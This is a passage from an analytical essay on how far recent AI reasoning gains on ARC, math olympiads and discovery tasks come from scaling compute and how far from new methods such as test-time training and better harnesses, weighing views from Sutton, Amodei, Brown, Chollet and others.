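| Full method, without rotations and other transformations in training | 13 |

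Test-time training and voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full set of 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The process took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 chip.

Those comparisons add compute as well as a procedure. A closer comparison applies two test-time training procedures to the same model, which came from a rival team. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes that team's procedure, which trains on 22,000 practice puzzles drawn from the whole evaluation set and other sources. The model scored 39.3 percent with that procedure and 53.0 percent with the one from Akyürek and colleagues, which trains a separate update for each puzzle, uses more transformations and votes in two stages. The way a system trains on the test problem clearly matters, though the two procedures may also have used different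 amounts of compute.

### How much do the transformations know about the puzzles?

Without the transformations in training, the system solved 13 puzzles instead of 29. People chose these transformations for ARC. They include rotations, flips, mirrored copies, small shifts, doubled resolution and shuffled colors. They teach the model that rules about shapes usually still hold when the orientation or colors change, though they don't reveal any puzzle's rule. By Sutton's standard, this is human knowledge of the domain.

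The model also had this kind of help before the test. Akyürek and colleagues first trained it on artificial puzzles, some of which came from programs a researcher had written to produce new examples of the 400 ARC training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC contest, notes that successful test-time training relied heavily on ARC-like data or carefully designed transformations.

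Making practice puzzles by leaving out a demonstration suits more kinds of task, since it requires only a few examples with answers. Akyürek and colleagues tried it without any transformations on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based tasks, giving the model ten examples of each. Test-time training scored 57.8 percent, against 50.5 percent when the model only read the examples. It helped most on tasks with regular patterns, such as matching parentheses, but reduced accuracy on Boolean expressions from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. This part of the method therefore works outside ARC, though the gain is much smaller than on ARC.

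### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time training as one example of a "refinement loop," which uses feedback to repeatedly improve a solution to a single puzzle. The loop can revise a model's weights, a computer program, English instructions or a chain of thought.

The 2025 contest winner, NVARC, combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic data. It solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. A loop from Poetiq raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent without changing the model's weights, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

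CompressARC uses no pretraining and no data from other puzzles. It trains a model with only 76,000 parameters from scratch on each test puzzle, looking for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card.

### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has the results that are hardest to explain by compute alone. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM, with 7 million parameters, scores 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent. TRM trained for about three days on four H100 chips, or roughly 290 GPU-hours, which is about one ten-thousandth of the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3.

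TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. A two-layer network updates the notes six times and then the draft once, and it runs this cycle three times in each improvement step. TRM takes up to 16 improvement steps, for a total of up to 672 layer computations. During training, the model gets a correction after every improvement step.

A 27-million-parameter network that predicted the answer directly scored only 21.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Making TRM larger also didn't help. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a four-layer version scored 79.5 percent, while the two-layer version scored 87.4 percent with about the same amount of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit because there are so few training puzzles. TRM therefore passes the matching test against a bigger network trained on the same data, which is the most obvious alternative.

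TRM has few parameters, but it depends heavily on the test puzzles. Its training data includes their demonstrations, each in about 1,000 transformed versions, and it learns a separate identifying code for each version. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of TRM that scored 40 percent. When they replaced the codes with blank or random ones, it solved nothing. Without voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle, it scored 29.25 percent.

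The recursion also matters less at test time than the design suggests. The copy reached 38.25 percent after its first improvement step and 40.5 percent after its fourth. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* analyzed TRM's predecessor, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the analysis found that repeated corrections during training raised HRM's accuracy from 19 to 39 percent, while its recursive structure added only about three points.

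TRM can't solve a new puzzle without further training, because the puzzle has no code yet. There is also little evidence that a trained model is useful outside its own family of puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate models for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested such models mostly on these three families. R1 scored far lower on the puzzles, but it can also write programs and answer history questions.

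### Does more training on the puzzle keep helping?

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) is the most useful test of whether test-time training is another way to scale compute. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck compared TRM with VARC, an 18-million-parameter model that treats the grids as images. They kept the test puzzles out of pretraining, then trained on each one separately, varying the number of training examples shown and the number of transformed versions those examples came from.

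Showing the models 20 times as many examples improved scores in all 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. Compute for the 400 puzzles rose from 10–18 GPU-hours to 149–198. With the additional examples and the best pretraining, VARC reached 40.0 percent and TRM 37.5 percent. Without pretraining, they reached 35.5 and 19.6 percent, so TRM learns something from other ARC puzzles that helps with new ones.

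Using 1,001 transformed versions instead of 51, with the number of examples fixed, helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. In one case, TRM without pretraining rose from 10.4 to 19.6 percent with almost the same number of GPU-hours, so this gain came from a better method at a fixed budget. Longer training uses more compute, but two budgets are too few to show whether the returns follow a regular curve. Each setting also had only one run.

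### AlphaProof practices on variants

Theorems can't be rotated to make new practice problems, so mathematics needs another source of them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a 3-billion-parameter network with tree search to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its main reinforcement learning run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

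For a hard problem, AlphaProof trains on the problem itself and on hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. A Gemini language model writes the variants, using instructions that draw on 791 example pairs of problems and variants. AlphaProof trains by trying to prove or disprove them and the original problem, and stops once it has proved the original. It solved three problems this way at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), taking two to three days for each.

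| Method | Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit test-time training with solving problems that more search could not. The table doesn't establish this, because even the smaller training budget is 100 times the largest search budget. Between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, each tenfold increase in search added about four points on both sets of problems. At that rate, search with 500 TPU-days would have solved about 56 percent of the IMO problems and 53 percent of the Putnam problems, two or three points less than test-time training. Search may well level off before then, but only a comparison at equal compute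 could show how much the training adds.

### Training for a single record

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares training with search at an equal number of attempts. Its method, TTT-Discover, uses reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, on a single scientific or engineering problem. Each run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500.

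TTT-Discover aims for one excellent solution, so the average quality of its attempts doesn't matter. It therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and β controls how strongly training favors the best attempts. With β = 2, an attempt that scores 2 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores 1. TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, which it picks with a version of AlphaZero's PUCT formula.

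One problem was to write the fastest program for an operation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on an H100 chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered, keeping the number of attempts the same:

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
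| TTT-Discover's | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's | Yes | 1,203 |

Most of the improvement came from building on earlier solutions. Training did almost nothing without those solutions, but the two together beat the best human. This comes close to passing the fixed-budget test, although counting attempts leaves out the compute used to update the weights.

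TTT-Discover also lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing up whole numbers, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Without any training, 25,600 independent attempts reached 0.380906, which also beat the previous record. On a related problem, TTT-Discover fell short of the existing record. The method needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, so it can't yet work with a right-or-wrong reward.

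Later systems try to get the same benefit with less training. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes, not the much larger model that writes the solutions. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) leaves all the weights fixed and stores lessons from earlier attempts in an external memory. It concludes that this is a more efficient alternative to test-time training for scientific discovery, so a system may need to learn from its attempts, but not necessarily by changing its weights.

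## What is the case that this is the bitter lesson again?

In 2019, five years before OpenAI announced o1, Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" named search and learning as the two most important ways to use massive computation in AI. Repeated sampling and tree search are forms of search, and reasoning reinforcement learning and test-time training are forms of learning. Pretraining uses only learning, so a reader of the essay might have expected language models to use search eventually. *o1 a technical primer* makes this argument and calls o1's gains from longer thinking "a missing piece of the Bitter Lesson."

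### A new dimension for scaling

In lecture slides, Noam Brown, who had already seen how search improved poker programs, argues from cost that reasoning models are "a new dimension for scaling." Training costs had grown rapidly, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny. Brown adds that a government could easily spend $10 million running a model. That is a billion times a penny, and no company could increase its training budget by anything near that factor.

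In Latent Space's June 2025 podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalls thinking that pretraining alone would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI had a different reason to work on reasoning. They expected to run out of text before chips, so they wanted to get more out of the data they had. This resembles the pattern in Sutton's essay, in which computation becomes plentiful and researchers find a way to use it.

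But finding the way took research. Brown had considered reasoning a "big unanswered research question" that would take a long time to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, had to persuade him that it might not be so hard. Brown also thinks the same technique would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, so both the idea and the computing power were needed.

In *Late o1 Thoughts*, Irpan (2024) suggests that o1 might be no better than an ordinary language model if both had the same small compute budget per answer. o1's training made it better at using a large budget. Irpan argues that if compute is the bottleneck, researchers should look for new places to spend it and pursue all of them, because the gains multiply.

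### Amodei's seven factors

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes three kinds of progress. First, models get better as developers spend more, so a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks and a $10 million model 40 percent. Second, better engineering achieves the same result for less money, so a twofold improvement would reach 40 percent for $5 million. Third, once in a while "a new type of scaling is added," and Amodei puts reasoning reinforcement learning in this category.

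Dario Amodei found DeepSeek's R1 much less interesting than its base model, DeepSeek-V3, because V3 contained real engineering innovations while R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the ARC Prize team considered much more important than R1. R1-Zero is also a better example for Amodei's side than R1, because its reasoning training included no worked solutions from people.

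In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, the February 2026 interview, Amodei lists what mattered in his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" document:

- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two factors, normalization and conditioning, that keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei argues that a clever new method "doesn't matter very much." He counts both predicting the next token and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning as objectives that scale. He says the results of reinforcement learning are "just the same" as those of pretraining, with math contest scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He says Anthropic sees this on many other tasks too, but he gives no figures.

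### What people still put in

Sutton's thesis is about human knowledge as well as compute, so a system isn't an example of it just because it uses a lot of compute. AlphaZero is a useful comparison because its developers gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules.

| What people supply to a reasoning model | What it is for | What AlphaZero used |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of words of text | Makes the model good enough to get some answers right | Nothing; it began with random play |
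| Worked demonstrations | Show the model how to reason and write clearly | Nothing |
| Answer keys and software tests | Identify successful attempts | The rules, which decide who won |
| Graders and rubrics | Score essays, plans and reports | The rules |
| Practice environments, such as codebases and office software | Respond to the model's actions | The rules, which determine the next position |

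The last three rows are less of a problem for the bitter lesson than they look. A software test defines success without specifying how to write the program. Any reinforcement learning system needs a goal, and Sutton himself says the choice of reward is arbitrary: in chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may be getting nuts. The rules of chess supply the goal, the grader and the environment with almost no extra work, but people have to build all three for most other tasks.

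Demonstrations contain knowledge of how to solve problems, but developers now need fewer of them from people. Most of the reasoning examples used to train R1 were the model's own correct answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, and its first round of fine-tuning on them produced a model that did worse than R1-Zero on the AIME.

The main difficulty with calling this the bitter lesson again is the pretraining text, which contains centuries of mathematics, including the methods a model later tries in its chain of thought. A reasoning model learns from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did, but it starts with a huge amount of human knowledge.

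Roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a broader objection in *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton. He argues that a method can reduce the need for human ingenuity in one place while requiring more of it elsewhere, and that ignoring this is "a terribly myopic view of the world." Engineers no longer write rules for fixing bugs, for example, but they do write the practice environments in which a model learns to fix them. The objection is more serious if this human work has to grow as fast as the compute. Cursor automated part of this work by having an agent make tasks out of existing code, but the DEEPRUBRIC agent stopped improving until its developers supplied more questions.

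### Sutton's dissent

Sutton is not convinced that language models follow his lesson. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he agrees that they use massive computation but says they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If they do, language models would join the hand-built chess and speech programs that relied on human knowledge and were surpassed.

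Sutton also objects that language models lack goals. A model trained to imitate text learns what a person would say, but it doesn't learn from what happens next whether saying that was right. Patel replied that a model trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that math is different, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He accepted that a math model can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection to imitation is therefore weaker against reasoning reinforcement learning, at least where a computer can check the result.

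*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience. Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The paper divides recent AI into an era of simulation, which included AlphaGo, an era of human data, which began with GPT-3, and the era of experience (TechRepublic, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). It also argues that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

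Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to pursue the alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled enormously by training on the internet, but relying on it may eventually hold them back because it is finite.

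On the same podcast, Sutton rejected the idea that developers could get around this limit with synthetic data, which he called "a big mistake." Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. Sutton also complained that a language model's weights never change while people use it. Test-time training is a partial exception, though the ARC system described earlier discards its changes after each puzzle.

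Sutton was a little more positive about the latest systems in a July 2026 interview with Jin Yezi of Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. He was disappointed that the field had spent eight years focusing on human data, but said the arrival of AI agents was a chance to return to learning from experience. Hu Hanyan (2026), reporting on a talk Sutton gave the same day, describes his proposed architecture, OaK, in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. Sutton acknowledged that nobody can build OaK yet.

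### Can a system start with human knowledge and then outgrow it?

Patel suggested to Sutton that most future compute may well go into learning from experience, but that a language model could be the starting point. Sutton replied that people could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad." He thinks this is because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he said he was speculating. Go supports his view, since AlphaGo learned from human games before it played itself, and AlphaZero did better without them.

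In an interview with Francois Chaubard, published by The Transcript Desk, Noam Brown says researchers spent years trying to repeat AlphaZero's success elsewhere. He says learning from scratch was the dominant approach in reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2021. It didn't work well in the video game StarCraft, which he attributes to the large number of possible actions. Pretraining on internet text then proved far more effective. Brown thinks reinforcement learning could in principle work without human data, given a big enough network and enough training, but he doesn't consider it practical.

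Brown also gave Latent Space a mathematical reason why AlphaZero's method does not carry over. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that will not lose to any opponent on average, which is what a chess player wants. Proving a theorem is not such a game, and the same sort of self-play in math can produce "really weird behavior." In his view, as of June 2025, language models had equivalents of AlphaGo's human training data and search, but not of the self-play that took it far beyond human level.

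So far, experience since AlphaZero counts against Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge always turns out badly. But his claim was about the long run, and chess programs with hand-written knowledge led for decades.

Patel suggested to Amodei that a system that could really learn would not need a custom practice environment to learn Excel or a web browser, though he wasn't sure Sutton would put it that way. Amodei answered by comparing the environments to the text used in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, perhaps a billion words, and did not generalize well. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relationship between them. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers move from math contests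 to code and then to many other tasks.

He concedes it is puzzling that models need trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He guesses that this doesn't matter, because training does some of what evolution did for the human brain, which is not a blank slate at birth.

If skills generalize as Amodei expects, people can build a limited set of training environments and the model will learn other skills from them. If they don't, people will have to build an environment for each new skill, and Javed's question about the vacation becomes a serious problem. Brown points to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, as proof that reasoning models can do well where success is hard to verify. Deep Research is evidence that training can work outside math and code, but it doesn't show that the skill came from math and code, since developers can also train such systems directly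 with graders.

### Could anything refute it?

The obvious objection is that if people call every successful technique that uses a lot of compute "scaling," no success can count against the bitter lesson. Amodei's phrase about adding a new type of scaling is open to this objection.

The dates are some evidence that these views were not formed in hindsight. Sutton named search and learning in 2019, and Amodei says he wrote his list in 2017. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong review of his interview, also doubts that he has rewritten his views in hindsight. But these early predictions were very broad. "Learning" covers almost everything in modern AI, and Amodei's list includes the data and the objective, which many new methods change.

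Sutton's recent comments make the problem worse. Language models count as a positive example of the bitter lesson if they keep improving, because they use computation, and as a negative example if they stall, because they relied on human knowledge. The bitter lesson fits both outcomes, so it doesn't predict which one will happen.

Sutton's original essay claims more specifically that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that it later levels off and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling search and learning. If he is right, no system can stay ahead because of hand-built knowledge while its general rivals get more and more compute. No system has done so in chess, where Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation, or in language-model reasoning.

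ARC comes closest to a counterexample. Hand-picked rotations and other transformations more than doubled one system's score, and Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, however, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro outscored the specialized system that won the 2025 contest. Gemini cost about four times as much per puzzle, so the comparison supports Sutton's argument but isn't conclusive.

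The thesis also rules out a lasting breakthrough that can't benefit from more compute. The Tiny Recursive Model beat R1 on ARC with a tiny fraction of R1's parameters, and it did worse on Sudoku when it was made larger. If models like it overtook large models across many kinds of work, Sutton would be wrong, but so far they have succeeded mainly on a few families of puzzles.

Amodei's claim that new methods hardly matter is easier to test, and as a general claim it is wrong. By his own account, about $1 million of reasoning reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, when training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions. Brown likewise credits his cheap six-player poker program to a better algorithm. Amodei could reply that reinforcement learning was on his list as a scalable objective, but that would narrow his claim to methods outside the list, and somebody still had to work out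 how to make that objective succeed with language models.

Oak Lab may provide a test that separates Sutton's view from Amodei's. If a system that learned continually from its own experience, with little human data, overtook today's models using a small fraction of their power, Sutton would be right and Amodei's list would have missed something important. If language models instead surpassed experts in work that nobody can easily check, Sutton's warning about starting from human knowledge would have been wrong in its most important case. Sutton told Jin that within eight years learning from experience will be as widely accepted as language models are now, which is a prediction about the field's opinion rather than the systems' performance.

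## What is the case that these are new methods?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles in 2019, argues that reasoning models succeeded because of a new idea. His main evidence is that language models had grown enormously for years but made almost no progress on ARC. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles and tests new models on them.

### From 5 percent to 87.5

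GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5 percent in 2024. That December, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, on 100 unpublished puzzles. It scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

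The scores of later models without reasoning training support him. GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors, reached only about 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 4.4 percent. Chollet (2025) says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization."

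The mid-2025 scores come from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, which also contains something close to a fixed-budget test. Grok 3 cost 0.93 cents per puzzle. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model on its low setting, cost 0.99 cents and scored 16.5 percent, three times Grok 3's score. The comparison is approximate because price is only a rough guide to compute.

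Chollet writes that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data is not enough. Amodei, who counts reinforcement learning as another thing to scale, could agree, because Chollet is criticizing scaling only in this narrow sense. Chollet also writes that o3 "proves that architecture is everything," which is misleading if it refers to the design of the neural network, because the changes OpenAI is known to have made were to how it trained and ran the model. If SemiAnalysis is right that o3 used GPT-4o's base model, the score rose from 5 to 75.7 percent without a new pretraining run.

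### How much of the jump did compute buy?

The last 12 points came from compute alone. This gain was about five points for each tenfold increase in compute, and it eliminated half of the remaining failures. ARC Prize's latest estimate of the cost per puzzle is $26 for six attempts and $4,560 for 1,024, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5.

Even the lower-compute setting used a lot of tokens. ARC Prize's token counts imply that o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, or 335,000 per puzzle. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on the math problems in DeepSeek's comparison. If it wrote about as much on ARC, o3-preview used nearly 500 times as many tokens to gain its first 70 points. But DeepSeek's voting test showed that GPT-4o had no good way to use extra tokens, and OpenAI's new training made the extra compute useful.

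The other complication is that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles, and Chollet acknowledged that ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. That training is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model that Akyürek and colleagues trained on ARC-style puzzles scored only 18.3 percent before they added test-time training, though it was much smaller than o3-preview and they used a different set of puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, a different model from the preview, scored 60.8 percent at 50 cents a puzzle.

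Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, was less impressed by how the scores had risen. ARC was supposed to reward solvers that needed little training on the domain, few examples and little compute. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Mitchell points out that the 2024 contest winners broke all three assumptions by training on large sets of ARC-like puzzles, making extra examples from each test puzzle and generating many candidate answers. She suggests calling this "the bitter lesson of ARC."

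Mitchell also asks whether o3 had learned the abstractions ARC was meant to test. She cites a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. The network had learned to react to particular arrangements of pixels, without any general concept of a paddle. A system could score high on ARC despite the same weakness, so Mitchell proposes testing systems on variations of each puzzle and on the same concepts in other domains.

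### What did o3 do differently?

Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model runs it, which works well for familiar tasks. An ARC puzzle requires a new combination of programs, and Chollet believed o3 could build one by searching through possible chains of thought. He guessed that a second model evaluated the candidates, much as AlphaZero's network evaluates positions.

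OpenAI had not published the method, so this was speculation. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who guessed instead that o1 and o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model," with no tree search. DeepSeek's R1 showed a month later that a model could reason well this way. If Lambert was right, the new method was mainly a way of training, and the search Chollet describes happens inside a single long text.

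Chollet saw two weaknesses in o3. Its "programs" were in English, so it could not run them to see whether they worked, and he thought it depended on chains of thought written by people. R1-Zero soon showed that reasoning models don't need such examples.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new benchmark kept the old format but combined more rules in each puzzle, so people took about five minutes to solve one instead of 30 seconds. A few months later, the best commercial system, Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6 percent, and o3 scored 6.5 percent. ARC Prize saw this as proof that "we still need new ideas for AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

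Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, estimates that the top scores had risen to 40 to 50 percent by December 2025, in a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. In the same article, Chollet calls the labs' approach "preemptive brute forcing," an attempt to guess every possible task in advance.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could work. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, has it solve them, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a new one rarely differs much from them. The paper's evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data comes from a chain of thought by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred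 to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's color code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether such training was deliberate or how much it helped.

If Chollet is right that the labs brute-forced ARC-AGI-2, the results are better evidence for Amodei than for him, because the labs would have given more data and compute to reasoning reinforcement learning, which they already had. Some company may have the new idea that ARC Prize considered necessary, but nobody has published one that accounts for the rise in scores. Chollet and his co-authors still consider the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought reasoning an advance comparable to the Transformer. That is compatible with his claim about brute forcing if the labs invented the method in 2024 and scaled it in 2025.

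### A test with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. At least two people with no special training had solved every game.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people:

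level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent on a level, and one who takes five times as many scores 4 percent, at which point ARC Prize stops the run. The formula caps the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more, so a player who matched the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 40 percent. Trial and error in the game lowers the score, but reasoning steps don't count as actions, so a model can raise its score by using more compute between moves.

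At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led the frontier models with 0.50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs to find out why. The models identified what individual actions did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but did not infer that it should aim the container before pouring. The models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and sometimes beat a level by accident and then applied a wrong theory to the next.

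Scores then rose quickly. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, and 99.9 percent with different software around the model.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its visible notes. The alternative harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

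ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
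| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, Astra's score rises by 45 points between low and max reasoning effort, but with the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

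This is probably because these games reward a player for remembering what it has learned. If a person forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad, careful thought would help them write better notes and work out again whatever the notes left out. Someone with a normal memory wouldn't need to do either. Much of Astra's thinking with the standard harness may have made up for lost memory in the same way.

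This would also help explain why, in the table's standard-harness results, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. When hidden reasoning is off, a model may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize's results don't establish this explanation, and chance could account for part of the difference.

With both harnesses, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest, probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. The six settings are therefore not six points on a curve of score against total compute.

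The adapter easily passes the fixed-budget test because it raised the score at every effort level and cost less each time. When both harnesses solved a game, it used 49 percent fewer tokens. It is a new method by the definition used here, and a general one, since preserving a model's reasoning involves no knowledge of the games. Some other harnesses do contain such knowledge. Researchers built one after seeing three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

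But scores of 97 to 100 percent leave almost no room for improvement, so the flat results don't show that thinking is unimportant once a model has a good memory. On a harder set of games, the scores might differ by effort level again.

### Who gets the credit for Astra?

Constantin's headline overstates the harness's contribution. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the new model accounts for a 55-point gain without the adapter. As Constantin notes, the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent mixes results from the two harnesses. A fair comparison would need Sol's score with the adapter.

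The 55 points are much harder to divide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment," which covers nearly every stage of development. To find out which bet produced the gain, someone would have to train versions of Astra with one change removed at a time, and only OpenAI could do that. The gain could have come from more compute on an old recipe, from a new recipe, or from practice on similar games.

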